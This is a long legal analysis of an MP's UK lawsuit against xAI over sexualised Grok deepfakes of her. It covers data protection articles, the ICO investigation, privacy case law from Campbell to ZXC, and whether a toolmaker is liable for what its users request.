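Accuracy is more doubtful. The 2018 Act defines "inaccurate", for its own purposes, as incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact. The picture is incorrect, because Asato did not pose for it, but it may not mislead anyone. Bird & Bird's *ICO's Third Consultation on Generative AI* describes the ICO's view that how accurate AI-generated text and images need to be depends on their purpose, so a model that invents storylines for games needs less accuracy than one that supplies facts. xAI could rely on that view, though the ICO presumably did not have sexual pictures of living people in mind. Asato may not argue inaccuracy, because Computer Weekly's report, which draws on her solicitors, mentions lawful, fair and transparent processing but not accuracy.

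**Article 6** requires a lawful basis for processing personal data. xAI cannot rely on consent, because it has to come from the person whose data it is, and Asato posted on the day of our imagined picture that she had not given it. The user cannot consent for her by agreeing to xAI's terms. xAI's most realistic basis is "legitimate interests", which applies only if the company has a legitimate aim, the processing is necessary for that aim, and the interests of the person affected do not override it.

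Offering people a creative tool is a legitimate aim, and so is political satire. If the user had asked for Asato dressed as a clown, xAI would have a respectable case. The bikini picture probably fails the necessity and balancing tests, because a company can run an image editor without letting it undress real people, as X's announcement two days later illustrates. Whether xAI has a case therefore depends on the picture, and xAI had no evident way to tell which pictures would pass before Grok posted them.

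**Article 9** gives extra protection to special categories of data, including data "concerning a natural person's sex life". If it applies, legitimate interests are not enough and xAI also needs one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent. None seems to fit, so it matters whether a fake sexual image counts as special category data. The law on this is unsettled.

The argument against treating the pictures as sensitive data is that a fabricated picture reveals nothing about Asato's actual sex life, and a picture in a bikini hardly concerns anybody's sex life. But the Court of Justice held in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, and in *Russmedia* it treated a false advert offering a woman's sexual services as sensitive data. Both rulings came after 2020, so an English judge is free to disagree with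 them. They also concerned information that readers might believe, and xAI says that nobody would believe its pictures.

Asato probably can't show that the bikini picture is data about her sex life. Her argument is stronger for the assault video because it depicts a sexual attack, although a judge might find it strange to treat an assault as part of the victim's sex life. She could also rely on another category, biometric data, which the UK GDPR defines as the product of "specific technical processing" that allows or confirms unique identification. But Article 9 covers biometric data only when the purpose is to identify someone, and Grok altered a picture of a person whose identity the user already knew.

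Article 21 lets a person object, on grounds relating to their own situation, to processing that rests on legitimate interests. The controller must then stop unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override the person's interests. An objection doesn't affect past processing, so it cannot make the first picture unlawful, but it could matter a great deal for later ones.

The evidence that Asato objected to xAI is thin. She said publicly in a post on 12 January that she had not consented, but a judge may doubt that a general post counts as an objection to xAI. Her complaint in February was to X, a different company. A solicitor's letter to xAI would be a much clearer objection, but the press reports do not give the date of one. It is also unclear how a developer would honour an objection of this kind. *PI response to ICO consultation on data subject rights and generative AI*, by the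 campaign group Privacy International, concluded that the major generative models are unable to uphold people's rights under the UK GDPR. If that is right, xAI has a practical problem, but Article 21 does not let a controller refuse an objection because it is unable to comply.

**Article 25** requires data protection by design and by default. A controller must take appropriate technical and organisational measures to implement the data protection principles, both when it decides on the means of processing and during the processing itself. Which measures are appropriate depends on the state of the art, the cost, the nature of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of the risks to people.

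Asato's complaint about design fits Article 25 best. The other articles concern what xAI did with her data after a request arrived, so xAI can reply that the user made the request. Article 25 applies to earlier choices. When xAI wrote the system prompt and decided which filters to run, it had a duty to consider what users might do with photographs of other people. The users' later requests are evidence that the risk was real, and xAI has a weak defence in saying that users wrote the prompts.

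On the facts, Asato has the stronger argument about the picture of 12 January. The misuse was already notorious, and X's restriction two days later largely stopped bikini pictures on the platform, which suggests that an effective measure was available and affordable. xAI can object that the law requires appropriate measures, not perfect ones, and that a court should not judge a design with hindsight. This objection would be stronger for a picture made in December, before the surge, than for one made during it.

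Article 25(2) gives Asato a further argument, which the press reports do not mention. It requires a controller's measures to ensure that, by default, personal data does not become accessible to an indefinite number of people "without the individual's intervention". Grok's account routinely posted its pictures publicly, and Asato had done nothing to cause this. xAI would presumably say that the user intervened by asking in public. But the provision protects the person whose data it is, so "the individual" more naturally means Asato.

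British regulators have similar expectations of developers. *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models*, published by the DRCF, a forum of four regulators that includes the ICO and Ofcom, accepts any method of releasing a model if the developer has appropriate safeguards. The ICO's detailed advice is still changing, and Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth* reports that the ICO has committed to new guidance on data protection by design.

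Article 25 binds only controllers. The recitals merely encourage software producers to consider data protection, so a company that sells a badly designed product but never processes anyone's data has not broken Article 25. If xAI persuades the court that users alone controlled image generation, Asato's argument about design would lose most of its basis in data protection law.

xAI might also invoke the exemption in the 2018 Act for journalism, art and literature, perhaps by describing the pictures as satire. No report indicates that it has. The exemption requires the controller to believe reasonably that publication is in the public interest, which is hard to claim for a picture no one at the company had looked at. It can also switch off much of Articles 5, 6, 9 and 21, but Article 25 is not on its list.

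### Does UK law reach an American company?

xAI is an American company, and Article 3 of the UK GDPR determines whether the legislation applies to it. If the company processed the data in the context of the activities of a British establishment, such as an office, the location of its servers makes no difference. Without such an establishment, the legislation still applies where the processing concerns people in the UK and relates either to offering them goods or services or to monitoring their behaviour there.

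Asato is in the UK, and people in Britain could use Grok, so the offer of services is her natural argument. The argument is weaker because Grok processed her data to serve somebody else. xAI could argue that the service and the data must concern the same person, and the user who requested a particular picture may not have been in Britain. The Court of Appeal took a generous approach in *Soriano v Forensic News* (2021), where it allowed a man to pursue a data protection claim against an American news website with a handful of British and European subscribers, though it decided only that his case was arguable. Grok has a far larger British audience than that website did.

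Monitoring fits the facts less well, because Grok did not track Asato's behaviour. In October 2025, the Upper Tribunal interpreted monitoring broadly in the ICO's case against Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, but Clearview's clients used its database to find and follow people.

The training claim may face more difficulty over territory, since xAI probably trained Grok in the United States. The photo agency Getty Images dropped part of its copyright case against Stability AI in 2025 because it could not show that training took place in Britain. Data protection law is more favourable to claimants on this point, because Article 3 depends on whose data is processed and what the processing relates to. Asato would still have to connect the training to a service xAI offered in the UK.

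Reports of xAI's defence do not mention a territorial challenge. Defendants normally dispute the English court's jurisdiction before filing a defence, so xAI has probably accepted that the High Court can hear the case. It could still argue at trial that the UK GDPR does not cover what it did.

### The Information Commissioner's investigation

The ICO is examining many of the same questions. It contacted X.AI LLC and X Internet Unlimited Company, the Dublin company in X's group, on 7 January, before users targeted Asato, and opened formal investigations into both on 3 February. The ICO (2026) announced that it would examine whether the companies had processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they had built appropriate safeguards into Grok's design and deployment. These are in substance the issues under Articles 5, 6 and 25. The ICO also gave creating manipulated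 imagery of real people as an example of high-risk processing, which is a helpful starting point for Asato.

The inclusion of xAI matters because Ofcom's powers were narrower. The Independent's *UK investigation launched into X over Grok AI’s sexual images* reported that Ofcom could not investigate xAI over illegal images made with the standalone Grok service because of how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. Data protection law has no such gap, provided xAI is a controller or processor the law covers.

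The ICO said in February that it had not decided whether there was enough evidence of a breach, and it has published no findings since. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reported in October that ten developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had made or promised improvements after pressure from the regulator. xAI was not one of the ten. The ICO cited its investigations of xAI and X when it warned that it would intervene against companies that expose people to avoidable harm. It is also preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making.

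The ICO has meanwhile taken a firmer public position on responsibility. On 24 November, its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) described Meta as responsible for its product's compliance "like any organisation developing or deploying AI agents". The statement shows the regulator's general attitude but adds little else to Asato's case, because it concerned a different kind of product and did not analyse who controls a user's request.

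If the ICO finds a breach, it can order changes and impose a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Its finding would not bind the High Court, which has to decide Asato's claim on the evidence before it. But the ICO can compel companies to hand over information, and its investigators plan to analyse Grok's technical design choices and safeguards. If it publishes a decision, Asato's lawyers could learn how parts of the system work that they have so far had to infer from press reports and xAI's published prompts.

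## Privacy law: can an obviously fake image misuse private information?

xAI argues that Asato can expect no privacy in pictures that sensible viewers would recognise as fake. This argument is central to its defence under privacy law, though under data protection law it makes little difference whether anyone believed the pictures were real. On privacy, both sides have to reason from cases about newspapers, memoirs and real photographs.

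### The two-stage test

The modern law of misuse of private information starts with the House of Lords' decision in *Campbell v MGN Limited* (2004). The Mirror had reported that the model Naomi Campbell was attending Narcotics Anonymous, and had printed covert photographs of her outside a meeting. She accepted that the paper could reveal her addiction, because she had publicly denied taking drugs, but she objected to the details of her treatment and to the pictures. She won by three votes to two, though the judges largely agreed on how to decide the case.

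A court first asks whether the claimant had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information. If she did not, the claim fails. Otherwise, the court weighs her right to respect for private life, under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, against the right to freedom of expression under Article 10. Neither right takes precedence. Baroness Hale called the first stage a "threshold test" and expected the publisher to win very often at the second.

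In *Murray v Big Pictures (UK) Limited* (2008), a case about photographs of J. K. Rowling's young son in the street, the Court of Appeal gave a non-exhaustive list of circumstances for the first stage. A judge considers who the claimant is, what she was doing and where, the nature and purpose of the intrusion, how it affected her, whether she consented, and how and why the publisher obtained the information.

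Both stages of the test are now settled law. In the UK Supreme Court's *Bloomberg LP v ZXC* (2022), an unnamed American businessman successfully sued the news company for reporting details of a criminal investigation into him. Neither side disputed the test, and the justices applied it unanimously.

### The defence and the reply

xAI's argument belongs to the first stage. According to the extract in Claims Journal, the company says that "reasonable and sensible persons" would understand the images it left online to be "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", and would not see them as "realistic images". It concludes that Asato has no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. If a judge agrees, there will be no balancing exercise, and xAI will never have to explain what public interest the pictures served. The argument depends mostly on the word "implausible", because an image can be AI-generated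 and fictitious and still fool everyone.

Audibert gave Asato's answer to Computer Weekly in July, before xAI filed its defence. She said the dispute would probably depend on whether a deepfake "is an image of the victim, in which she has an expectation of privacy". She thinks an image made to look exactly like someone, in order to degrade or harm them, is a misuse of their private information.

The likeness helps to show that the pictures are about Asato, and the purpose counts in her favour under *Murray*. But she also has to show that their content is private. A cruel newspaper cartoon can look like an MP and be intended to degrade her, yet few lawyers would call it a misuse of private information.

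xAI has a problem of its own, which is that its argument looks at the pictures through the eyes of the viewer. In *Campbell*, the Court of Appeal had asked whether a reader would find the disclosure offensive. Lord Hope held that this was wrong and that it "greatly reduces the level of protection". The question for him was how a reasonable person would feel in the claimant's position, faced with the same publicity. The legal blog Panopticon's *Bloomberg v ZXC* records that the Supreme Court adopted his formulation. A reasonable woman in Asato's position could be badly distressed by these pictures while knowing that nobody believed them.

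xAI can reply that Lord Hope was discussing offence, not belief, and that nobody can expect privacy for information that does not exist. It can also point out that viewers' reactions did matter in *ZXC*, where the justices considered how other people would treat a man they knew to be under investigation. So what viewers believe is relevant to how much harm a publication does, but it is not the test for whether the claimant could expect privacy.

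### False information can be private

A defendant cannot defeat a privacy claim simply by proving that what it published was untrue. The main authority is the Court of Appeal's judgment in *McKennitt v Ash* (2006). Loreena McKennitt, a Canadian folk singer, sued over a book by a former friend, Niema Ash. The trial judge found that most or all of the book's allegations about a property dispute between them were false. Ash then argued that false statements could not be private and that McKennitt should have sued for defamation.

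The court rejected this argument. Lord Justice Buxton held that if a matter is "by its nature" the kind the law protects, it remains protected even if it is false. Lord Justice Longmore called truth or falsity an "irrelevant inquiry" at this stage. In *ZXC*, the Supreme Court also held that the tort protects private life whether the information is true or false, and it declined to import concepts from defamation.

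These rulings address xAI's defence that the images are "fictitious", but don't fully address its claim that they are "implausible". Readers of Ash's book could believe what she wrote, and its falsity came out only at trial. In *Campbell*, Lord Hope left some room for xAI's argument by distinguishing inaccuracies that "deprive the information of its intrusive quality" from those that do not. The Mirror's errors were trivial, such as a caption that described Campbell as arriving at a meeting she was leaving. xAI could argue that its pictures, by contrast, are entirely false and that everyone can see it.

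The closest case is *P v Quigley* (2008), in which the High Court stopped a man from publishing an online novella that depicted a thinly disguised version of a real couple engaging in "unsavoury" sexual practices. Moosavian, a law lecturer at Leeds University, cites the case in *How misuse of private information can protect the targets of unauthorised intimate deepfakes* (2026). She argues that if the tort covers written sexual fiction, it should also cover visual sexual fiction, because courts usually regard pictures as more intrusive than words.

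This is a good argument, and *Quigley* is probably Asato's most useful precedent, but a court could still distinguish it. Readers who recognise a thinly disguised character may wonder how much of the story is true, whereas xAI says that nobody would wonder whether its pictures are real.

Lord Justice Buxton also warned in *McKennitt* that a court may treat a privacy claim as an abuse of process if the claimant's real complaint is that a statement is false and she sues in privacy to avoid the rules of defamation. *Privacy, defamation and ZXC v Bloomberg* (2022), an article in the Journal of Media Law, argues that the Supreme Court has since moved the privacy tort firmly into defamation's territory by using it to protect reputation. Asato should be fairly safe from the abuse-of-process objection, because her complaint is about consent and would stand even if every viewer knew the pictures were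 fake. xAI's argument that the pictures are implausible helps her, because it makes her claim look less like a disguised claim about reputation.

### Photographs and control of one's image

English courts have many times protected people shown in sexual images. Moosavian lists *Mosley v News Group* (2008), *AMP v Persons Unknown* (2011) and *Contostavlos v Mendahun* (2012), all of which involved intimate pictures or footage of real events.

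Asato's case is harder because English law, unlike French law, gives people no general right to control their own image. Baroness Hale said in *Campbell* that there is no such right in English law. A picture of Naomi Campbell going out for a bottle of milk would not have given Campbell a claim, because the photographed activity had to be private.

Later cases have softened this position. In *Reklos v Greece* (2009), which concerned photographs of a newborn baby in a clinic, the European Court of Human Rights held that protecting a person's image presupposes a right to control its use. Moosavian notes that English judges quoted this passage in *Weller v Associated News* (2014) and *Stoute v News Group* (2023), although they continue to deny that an image right exists. She thinks the shift could help people in Asato's position.

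The shift has limits, however, and quoting *Reklos* is not enough to win a case. The couple in *Stoute* failed to stop a newspaper from publishing pictures of them on a public beach in Barbados.

Lord Hoffmann's reasoning in *Campbell* may help Asato more. He dissented on the outcome, but he expected no disagreement about the principles. He said that widely publishing a photograph of someone in "a situation of humiliation or severe embarrassment" may infringe their privacy even if it was taken in a public place. His example was *Peck v United Kingdom* (2003), in which broadcasters showed security camera footage of a man in a high street at a moment of great distress. Passers-by could have seen him, but he could not have foreseen an audience of that size. Asato likewise agreed to people seeing her public photographs, but not to what came afterwards. Unlike the footage in *Peck*, however, the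 images of her show a humiliating situation that Grok invented.

### A revealed fact, an intrusion or a loss of dignity

Asato told the Associated Press (2026) that nobody would be able to walk up to her in the street, strip her and put her in a bikini. The comparison explains why the pictures are offensive, but it is legally awkward for her. In *Campbell*, Lord Nicholls used strip-searches as his example of an invasion of privacy that involves no publication of information. Baroness Hale recalled *Wainwright v Home Office* (2003), in which prison staff strip-searched a mother and her disabled son, and the common law gave them no remedy for the invasion of their privacy. English law has no general tort of invasion of privacy, and the judges in *Campbell* declined to create one.

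The tort clearly covers the disclosure of a private fact, but Grok's pictures disclosed none. It also covers some intrusions. In *PJS v News Group* (2016), the Supreme Court kept an injunction against reporting a celebrity's sexual encounters, even though foreign newspapers and websites had already named him. The justices thought that fresh coverage in the English press would still intrude on him and his family. That ruling suggests that a publication can be wrongful without revealing anything new. But the facts about the celebrity were private before anyone published them, and Asato has no equivalent secret.

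Dignity fits her complaint best. According to JURIST, she argues that Grok strips women of their personal autonomy by letting users manipulate their images without consent. Lord Hoffmann similarly said in *Campbell* that the tort protects "human autonomy and dignity", including the right to the esteem and respect of other people. However, he was explaining why the law protects private information. He did not hold that every affront to dignity is a misuse of private information, and Lord Hope doubted that the law's focus had shifted at all.

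Asato's most promising way to connect dignity with information is through *McKennitt*. A sexual picture of an identifiable woman conveys something about her body or sexual life, which are private subjects by nature, and the law already accepts that private information can be false. The judge would then only have to decide what the picture is about, not whether it reveals anything true. Moosavian believes "modest adjustments" to the test would be enough. That seems right for the most explicit material, though a higher court may have to confirm it.

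### Whether belief or a label should matter

If a "made by AI" label defeated the claim, anyone could add one to a convincing sexual fake of a real woman and publish it, and the tort would not protect her. A judge is unlikely to want that result. But if labels and realism never mattered, the tort might extend to crude drawings and political cartoons, which would be equally bad.

A possible compromise is to ask whether the picture looks like a photograph of the claimant, rather than whether viewers think the event took place. A viewer can know that a picture is fake and still see what appears to be Asato's body. The recent criminal offences broadly take this approach. A fabricated intimate image counts if it appears to be a photograph or film of the person, and the prosecution does not have to prove that the image fooled anyone. Those offences do not define the civil wrong, but they show that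 Parliament did not regard deception as the only harm.

The context on X helps xAI. A viewer could see the user's request and the name of Grok's account beside the picture, which together make a very clear label. But people can save the picture and repost it without that context. The judge will have to decide whether the reasonable viewer sees the original post or an unexplained copy.

Some of the academic support for Asato's claim is also weaker if the images misled nobody. Moosavian argues for protection partly because deepfakes can persuade audiences that events happened. Her other reason, that pictures intrude more than words, does not depend on deception.

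### A bikini edit of a public photograph

Several of the *Murray* circumstances favour Asato when the picture is one that Grok made from an ordinary news photograph. She had not consented, and had said so publicly on 12 January. The edit was sexual, the users' apparent purpose was to humiliate her for criticising such edits, and she describes serious distress. Another circumstance, how the publisher obtained the information, helps neither side much because it fits a newspaper with a source better than a machine that generates a fake picture.

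The weak point in Asato's privacy claim is what the image shows. Moosavian reads *ZXC* as confirming that people can usually expect privacy for their nude bodies, but a woman in a bikini is not nude, and many people wear bikinis in front of strangers. If a newspaper had printed a real photograph of Asato in a bikini on a crowded beach, her claim would be uncertain, and a judge may hesitate to give a fake picture more protection than a real one.

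But a person on a beach has chosen how to appear and in front of whom, while Grok's pictures removed that choice. Lord Hoffmann's point about humiliation also matters more if the pose or the user's request made the picture sexual. The judge could therefore decide differently on a plain edit and a sexualised one, and may need to consider each picture separately.

The argument that the images are "implausible" is weakest for the bikini edit. An MP could plausibly wear a bikini, and someone who saw a realistic edit without the conversation around it could easily take it for a holiday photograph. News reports do not list the pictures that xAI left online, but if they include realistic bikini edits, the company will have to rely on the context to show that nobody could have believed they were real.

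### The assault video

Asato's claim is much stronger for the video. Claims Journal quotes a description of it as showing her "being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault". Real footage of such events would clearly be private. Under *McKennitt*, the video's falsity should not matter, because its subject is by nature one the law protects. The absence of nudity also makes little difference, because the private subject is the assault.

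The video is more intrusive because whoever requested it used a television interview with Asato, so the victim has her real face and comes from footage of her doing her job. She had agreed to the interview being public, but under *Peck*, agreeing to be seen in one setting does not mean accepting every later use. A reasonable person in her position might also take the video as a threat, and learning that viewers thought it was fake would do little to reassure her.

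xAI has removed the video for breaching its terms. This isn't an admission that it was unlawful, because a company can ban far more than the law does, and courts do not want to discourage companies from removing harmful material. Nor does the removal show that the images xAI kept were lawful, since xAI wrote the rules it applied to them.

xAI's removal of the video creates a problem for its defence. A video of an MP being drugged by a group of men is much less plausible than a picture of her in a bikini. If implausibility prevented any harm, the video would be the least harmful item in the case, yet xAI removed it and kept others. The company evidently recognises that a fictional scene can wrong the person in it whether or not anyone believes it. xAI can fairly reply that its terms cover taste, safety and harassment, while the tort covers only private information. That reply might succeed,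 but xAI would then need to explain why a sexual assault is not a private subject.

### Satire, political criticism and an MP's privacy

If Asato passes the first stage, the judge must consider freedom of expression. The quoted extracts from xAI's defence do not show what xAI argues on this point. Its natural argument is that Asato is an elected politician who had entered a public debate about Grok, and that users were mocking her for it. In *Campbell*, Baroness Hale ranked political speech as the kind most deserving of protection, and she included revelations about elected politicians that are relevant to their role in public life.

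Politicians still have private lives. In *McKennitt*, the Court of Appeal followed European case law that separates reporting on politicians "in the exercise of their functions" from reporting private details that contribute nothing to public debate. In *Campbell*, Lord Hoffmann gave the example of a politician who has a sexual relationship with someone she appointed to public office. Newspapers could report the relationship, but intimate photographs would be "too intrusive and demeaning". If real photographs go too far even in that case, it is hard to see how an invented sexual picture of an MP who has done nothing wrong could be acceptable as political information.

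xAI's insistence that the pictures are fictitious also hurts it at this stage. In *McKennitt*, the falsity of Ash's allegations did not defeat the privacy claim, but it did undermine her argument that the public needed to know about them. A fabricated picture of Asato tells voters nothing about her. It can only be defended as opinion, art or a joke.

The best authority for that defence is probably *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v Austria* (2007). The European Court of Human Rights considered a painting that showed public figures, several of them politicians, naked and engaged in sexual acts. The artist painted the bodies and used newspaper photographs for the faces. By four votes to three, the court held that Austria had violated Article 10 by banning the painting from exhibition. The majority saw the painting as a caricature that did not try to suggest reality, and as a sort of counter-attack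 on a party whose members had criticised the artist.

The parallel with users who targeted Asato after she criticised Grok is uncomfortable, and it means Moosavian goes slightly too far when she says sexual deepfakes could not credibly count as satire. Her view is stronger where a picture misleads its audience, but xAI denies that these pictures did.

Even so, English courts must take European rulings on the Convention into account but do not always have to follow them, and a judge could easily distinguish the painting from the pictures of Asato. The painting was a large group scene by an artist with a recognisable style, and nobody could have mistaken the bodies for photographs. The pictures of Asato look like photographs, single out one woman and make no obvious point beyond her humiliation. A picture of Asato as a censor with giant scissors would be easy to defend as satire, and a bikini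 edit with a pointed caption might be arguable. The assault video has almost no chance of being defended, because a threat of sexual violence discourages people from taking part in politics and so works against the debate that Article 10 protects.

It is also unclear whose expression is at stake. xAI says it did not determine what users asked for, so any political opinion in the pictures presumably belonged to the users. The company could still rely on their freedom to speak and on the public's freedom to receive what they said. Its own interest looks mainly commercial, and Moosavian notes that courts have routinely rejected commercial arguments when tabloid newspapers used them to justify intrusive stories. If Grok added sexual details that no user had requested, those details would be the hardest part of the pictures to justify under Article 10, because they expressed nobody's political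 opinion.

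## When the user gives the instruction, is the toolmaker also liable?

If a judge decided that a picture of Asato misused her private information, Asato would still have to show that xAI is liable for it, because a user asked for the picture. She could argue that xAI is directly liable because it used or disclosed the information itself. Or she could argue that the user committed the wrong and that xAI was involved closely enough to share liability. English law recognises two forms of such involvement: procuring a wrong and taking part in a common design.

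| Route | What Asato would have to prove |
|---|---|
| Direct misuse | xAI itself used or disclosed her private information without sufficient justification |
| Procuring | The user committed a wrong; xAI caused the user to do it, for example by persuasion or instruction; xAI intended the act and knew the essential facts that made it wrongful |
| Common design | The user committed a wrong; xAI gave more than trivial help; the two shared an intention that the act should happen; xAI knew the essential facts |

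Data protection law addresses the same problem through its test for who counts as a controller, so the choice of route to liability matters mainly for the privacy ground. Asato's public statements focus on what xAI built and published, which suggests that she relies mostly on direct liability.

### Did xAI itself use the information?

In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), a customer sued an electronics retailer after hackers broke into its systems. The High Court dismissed his claim for misuse of private information before trial because misuse requires a positive act, and the retailer had only failed to keep the hackers out. If Asato complained only that xAI failed to stop its users, she would have the same problem.

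But her complaint goes further, because the user only typed a request. xAI's system made the picture under xAI's instructions, and Grok's account, which Asato says xAI controls, posted it. If a photographic studio made a fake sexual picture of a local woman for a customer and hung it in its window, few people would say that only the customer had done anything to her.

xAI can reply that someone at the studio reads the order, whereas nobody at xAI saw the requests about Asato. How much that matters is unsettled. In *Campbell*, Lord Nicholls described a duty on a person who "knows or ought to know" that information is private, and "ought to know" is a fairly low bar for a company whose product was already notorious for such pictures. xAI could cite *Vestergaard v Bestnet* (2013) in response. There the Supreme Court held that an employee was not liable for the misuse of trade secrets because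 she did not know that anyone was misusing them. That case concerned confidential business information and an individual who had helped others, so it is not a close match, but the privacy tort grew out of the law of confidence and a judge may look there for guidance.

### The tape recorder case

The strongest authority for xAI is the House of Lords' decision in *C.B.S. Songs Ltd v Amstrad Consumer Electronics Plc* (1988). Amstrad made twin-deck tape recorders that could copy a pre-recorded cassette on to a blank one at high speed, and the retailer Dixons sold them. The record industry argued that it was unlawful to make equipment that the public would use to copy records, or at least to advertise it in a way that encouraged copying.

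Lord Templeman noted that a person could copy a £5 or £10 recording for less than £1, and that there were on average two infringing copies for every authorised one. Record companies could rarely catch people copying at home, and suing one of them would have done little to deter the rest.

The record companies still lost. Lord Templeman accepted that a defendant who procures an infringement by "inducement, incitement or persuasion" is jointly liable with the infringer. But Amstrad had only sold and advertised a machine that had both lawful and unlawful uses. The buyer who copied unlawfully did so "because he chooses to do so". There was no common design either, since buyers decided independently how to use their machines.

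xAI's argument about who determined the prompts closely resembles this reasoning. Most image editing is lawful, and the person who asked for a picture of Asato chose to ask. *Amstrad* also blocks two easy arguments against xAI. Asato cannot establish joint liability simply by showing that xAI knew many people misused Grok, because Amstrad must have known the same about its recorders. Nor can she rely on how hard it is to find anonymous users, because the record industry had that difficulty too.

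### What it takes to share in the user's wrong

Later cases show how much involvement the law requires. In *Fish & Fish v Sea Shepherd* (2015), campaigners against overfishing rammed a tuna cage off Malta, and their divers cut the netting and released the fish. The fish farm sued the campaign's British company, which had helped raise money for the operation and passed on £1,730 in donations. The Supreme Court found for the company by three to two, because the trial judge had been entitled to treat its contribution as minimal.

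The judgments in that case are more useful to Asato than the result. Lord Neuberger said that a defendant who shared in the design could be liable if they appreciated that a wrong was "in practical terms, inevitable" in certain circumstances, though merely believing that others might commit a wrong was not enough. Lord Sumption added that a conditional intention is still an intention. Asato could argue that by 11 January xAI knew that some users would ask for sexual pictures of any woman who annoyed them.

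Asato would still need to prove a shared intention, which is much harder. The UK Supreme Court's *Lifestyle Equities CV and another v Ahmed and another* (2024) explained that people act together only if each understands the other to share the aim. That requires some communication between them, though it can be wordless, as when two people row a boat in time. Users communicated with Grok, but Grok is software, and the fact that it produced the images does not show that anyone at xAI wanted a picture of Asato. xAI presumably wanted people to use its product.

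*Lifestyle Equities* also made the knowledge requirement stricter. Kashif and Bushra Ahmed were directors of a company that sold clothes with "Santa Monica Polo Club" logos, which infringed the trade marks of the Beverly Hills Polo Club. A company can infringe a trade mark without knowing it, and the lower courts thought that the directors could share its liability without knowing either. The trial judge ordered them to hand over £144,192 and £57,007 in profits from their salaries. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the finding of liability. Lord Leggatt held that an accessory must know the essential facts that make the act wrongful, even if the main wrongdoer need not. Deliberately turning a blind eye to those facts counts as knowledge, and it is no defence that the accessory didn't know the act was unlawful.

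The essential facts about a picture of Asato probably include that it showed a real woman in a sexual way and that she had not agreed to it. No one at xAI is known to have had those facts when Grok made the first pictures. General awareness of a scandal is weaker than knowledge about her, although a company that expected such requests and chose not to look might be turning a blind eye. A letter from her lawyers would have changed xAI's position on any pictures made afterwards. xAI would not automatically be treated as knowing what X learned from her complaints in February.

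Treating the user as the main wrongdoer also seems odd. Amstrad's customers did the copying themselves, at home, on machines they owned, whereas the people who targeted Asato asked for a picture and xAI's system made it. On those facts, the user looks more like the person who procured the wrong, and xAI more like the one who carried it out. This is another reason to expect Asato to put direct liability first.

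If she does need joint liability, she does not have to sue the users or even find them. Since *Lumley v Gye* (1853), English courts have accepted that a claimant may sue a procurer alone. But she would have to prove that each user committed a wrong, so xAI could raise any defence the user would have had.

### Why a live service differs from a tape recorder

Once Dixons had sold a recorder, Amstrad could not watch what the buyer did with it, change how it worked or block a particular cassette. xAI runs Grok on its own systems. It sets instructions that apply to each request, can change them overnight, and can block individual requests. After the group limited image requests on X to subscribers in January, it was also earning money from the people who made them.

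Courts have treated continuing control as important. In *Twentieth Century Fox v Newzbin* (2010), film studios sued a members' website that indexed pirated films and gave subscribers an easy way to download them. The High Court judge said that, in deciding whether a supplier has authorised copying, the relevant circumstances could include how much control it keeps and whether it has taken any steps to prevent infringement. He found Newzbin liable for authorising and procuring its members' copying and for sharing a common design with them. Authorising is a separate wrong under copyright legislation, so the test does not apply neatly to privacy, but the case shows that *Amstrad* does not protect every business whose customers operate the tool themselves.

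*L'Oréal v eBay* (2009) shows the limits of this argument. eBay also ran a live service, could remove listings and earned fees from sellers, some of whom sold counterfeit cosmetics. The High Court held that eBay was not jointly liable with those sellers, because it had no legal duty to prevent their infringements, and knowingly helping them for profit was not enough. Newzbin, by contrast, had organised its site around films that its members could not lawfully copy. Grok in January was probably between the two, because it was a general service but had a sexual setting and very few restrictions.

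The power to refuse a request is therefore unlikely, on its own, to make xAI liable for a user's act. Control matters more to direct liability, because it helps show that xAI itself made the picture. That would distinguish xAI from eBay, which did not manufacture the cosmetics, and Amstrad, which did not copy the records.

Parliament has since created an offence aimed at toolmakers. Slaughter and May said in June that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 would make it illegal for a company or its officers to make, adapt or supply a thing for use as a generator of purported intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years. The offence was due to take effect on 29 June, so it would not cover the pictures made in January. Nor does it by itself give victims a right to sue. xAI could also argue that a general image editor is not a thing "for use as" such a generator.

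### Who was responsible for Getty's watermarks?

The closest English decision on a generative model is the High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). Stability AI developed Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written prompts. Some of those images contained distorted copies of the watermarks the photo agency Getty puts on its pictures, and Getty sued for trade mark infringement, among other things. To infringe a trade mark, a company must itself "use" the sign, which involves active behaviour and some control over the act. Stability argued that its users had that control.

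Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected that argument. Stability's barrister conceded under questioning that it was an overstatement to call the user completely in control. Hany Farid, an expert witness, contrasted Stable Diffusion with Photoshop, where the user places every pixel. With Stable Diffusion, he said, "at some point I push a button and I lose control". The judge accepted his evidence that users control their prompts but not the model's training or the filters on its output.

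She also held that Stability had done more than create the technical conditions for someone else's use, which is how European judges had described Google's role in selling advertising keywords. Stability had trained the later versions of the model and chosen the data. It had more control over images made on its own platforms than over those made by people who downloaded the model, because its platforms checked both prompts and results. Grok on X resembles those platforms, so this part of the judgment helps Asato. One of Stability's witnesses also described a filter that scanned prompts for celebrities' names and modified them where necessary. That evidence makes it harder for a developer to say that checking for a real person's name is impractical.

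Stability's terms of service did not protect it either. The judge said that even if users had read that they were wholly responsible for their images, this would not mean that Stability lacked actual control. A similar clause in xAI's terms would presumably help xAI no more, particularly against Asato, who did not request the pictures or agree to any terms for making them.

Getty went a little further, saying, according to Verdict, that the court had confirmed that responsibility for the trade marks in the images "lies with the model provider". That is a fair account of the ruling on watermarks, but it shouldn't be extended to everything a model produces. Both sides agreed that no user wants a watermark across a picture, and the judge relied heavily on that. If nobody asked for a watermark, and it appeared because of the training data, only Stability could have controlled it.

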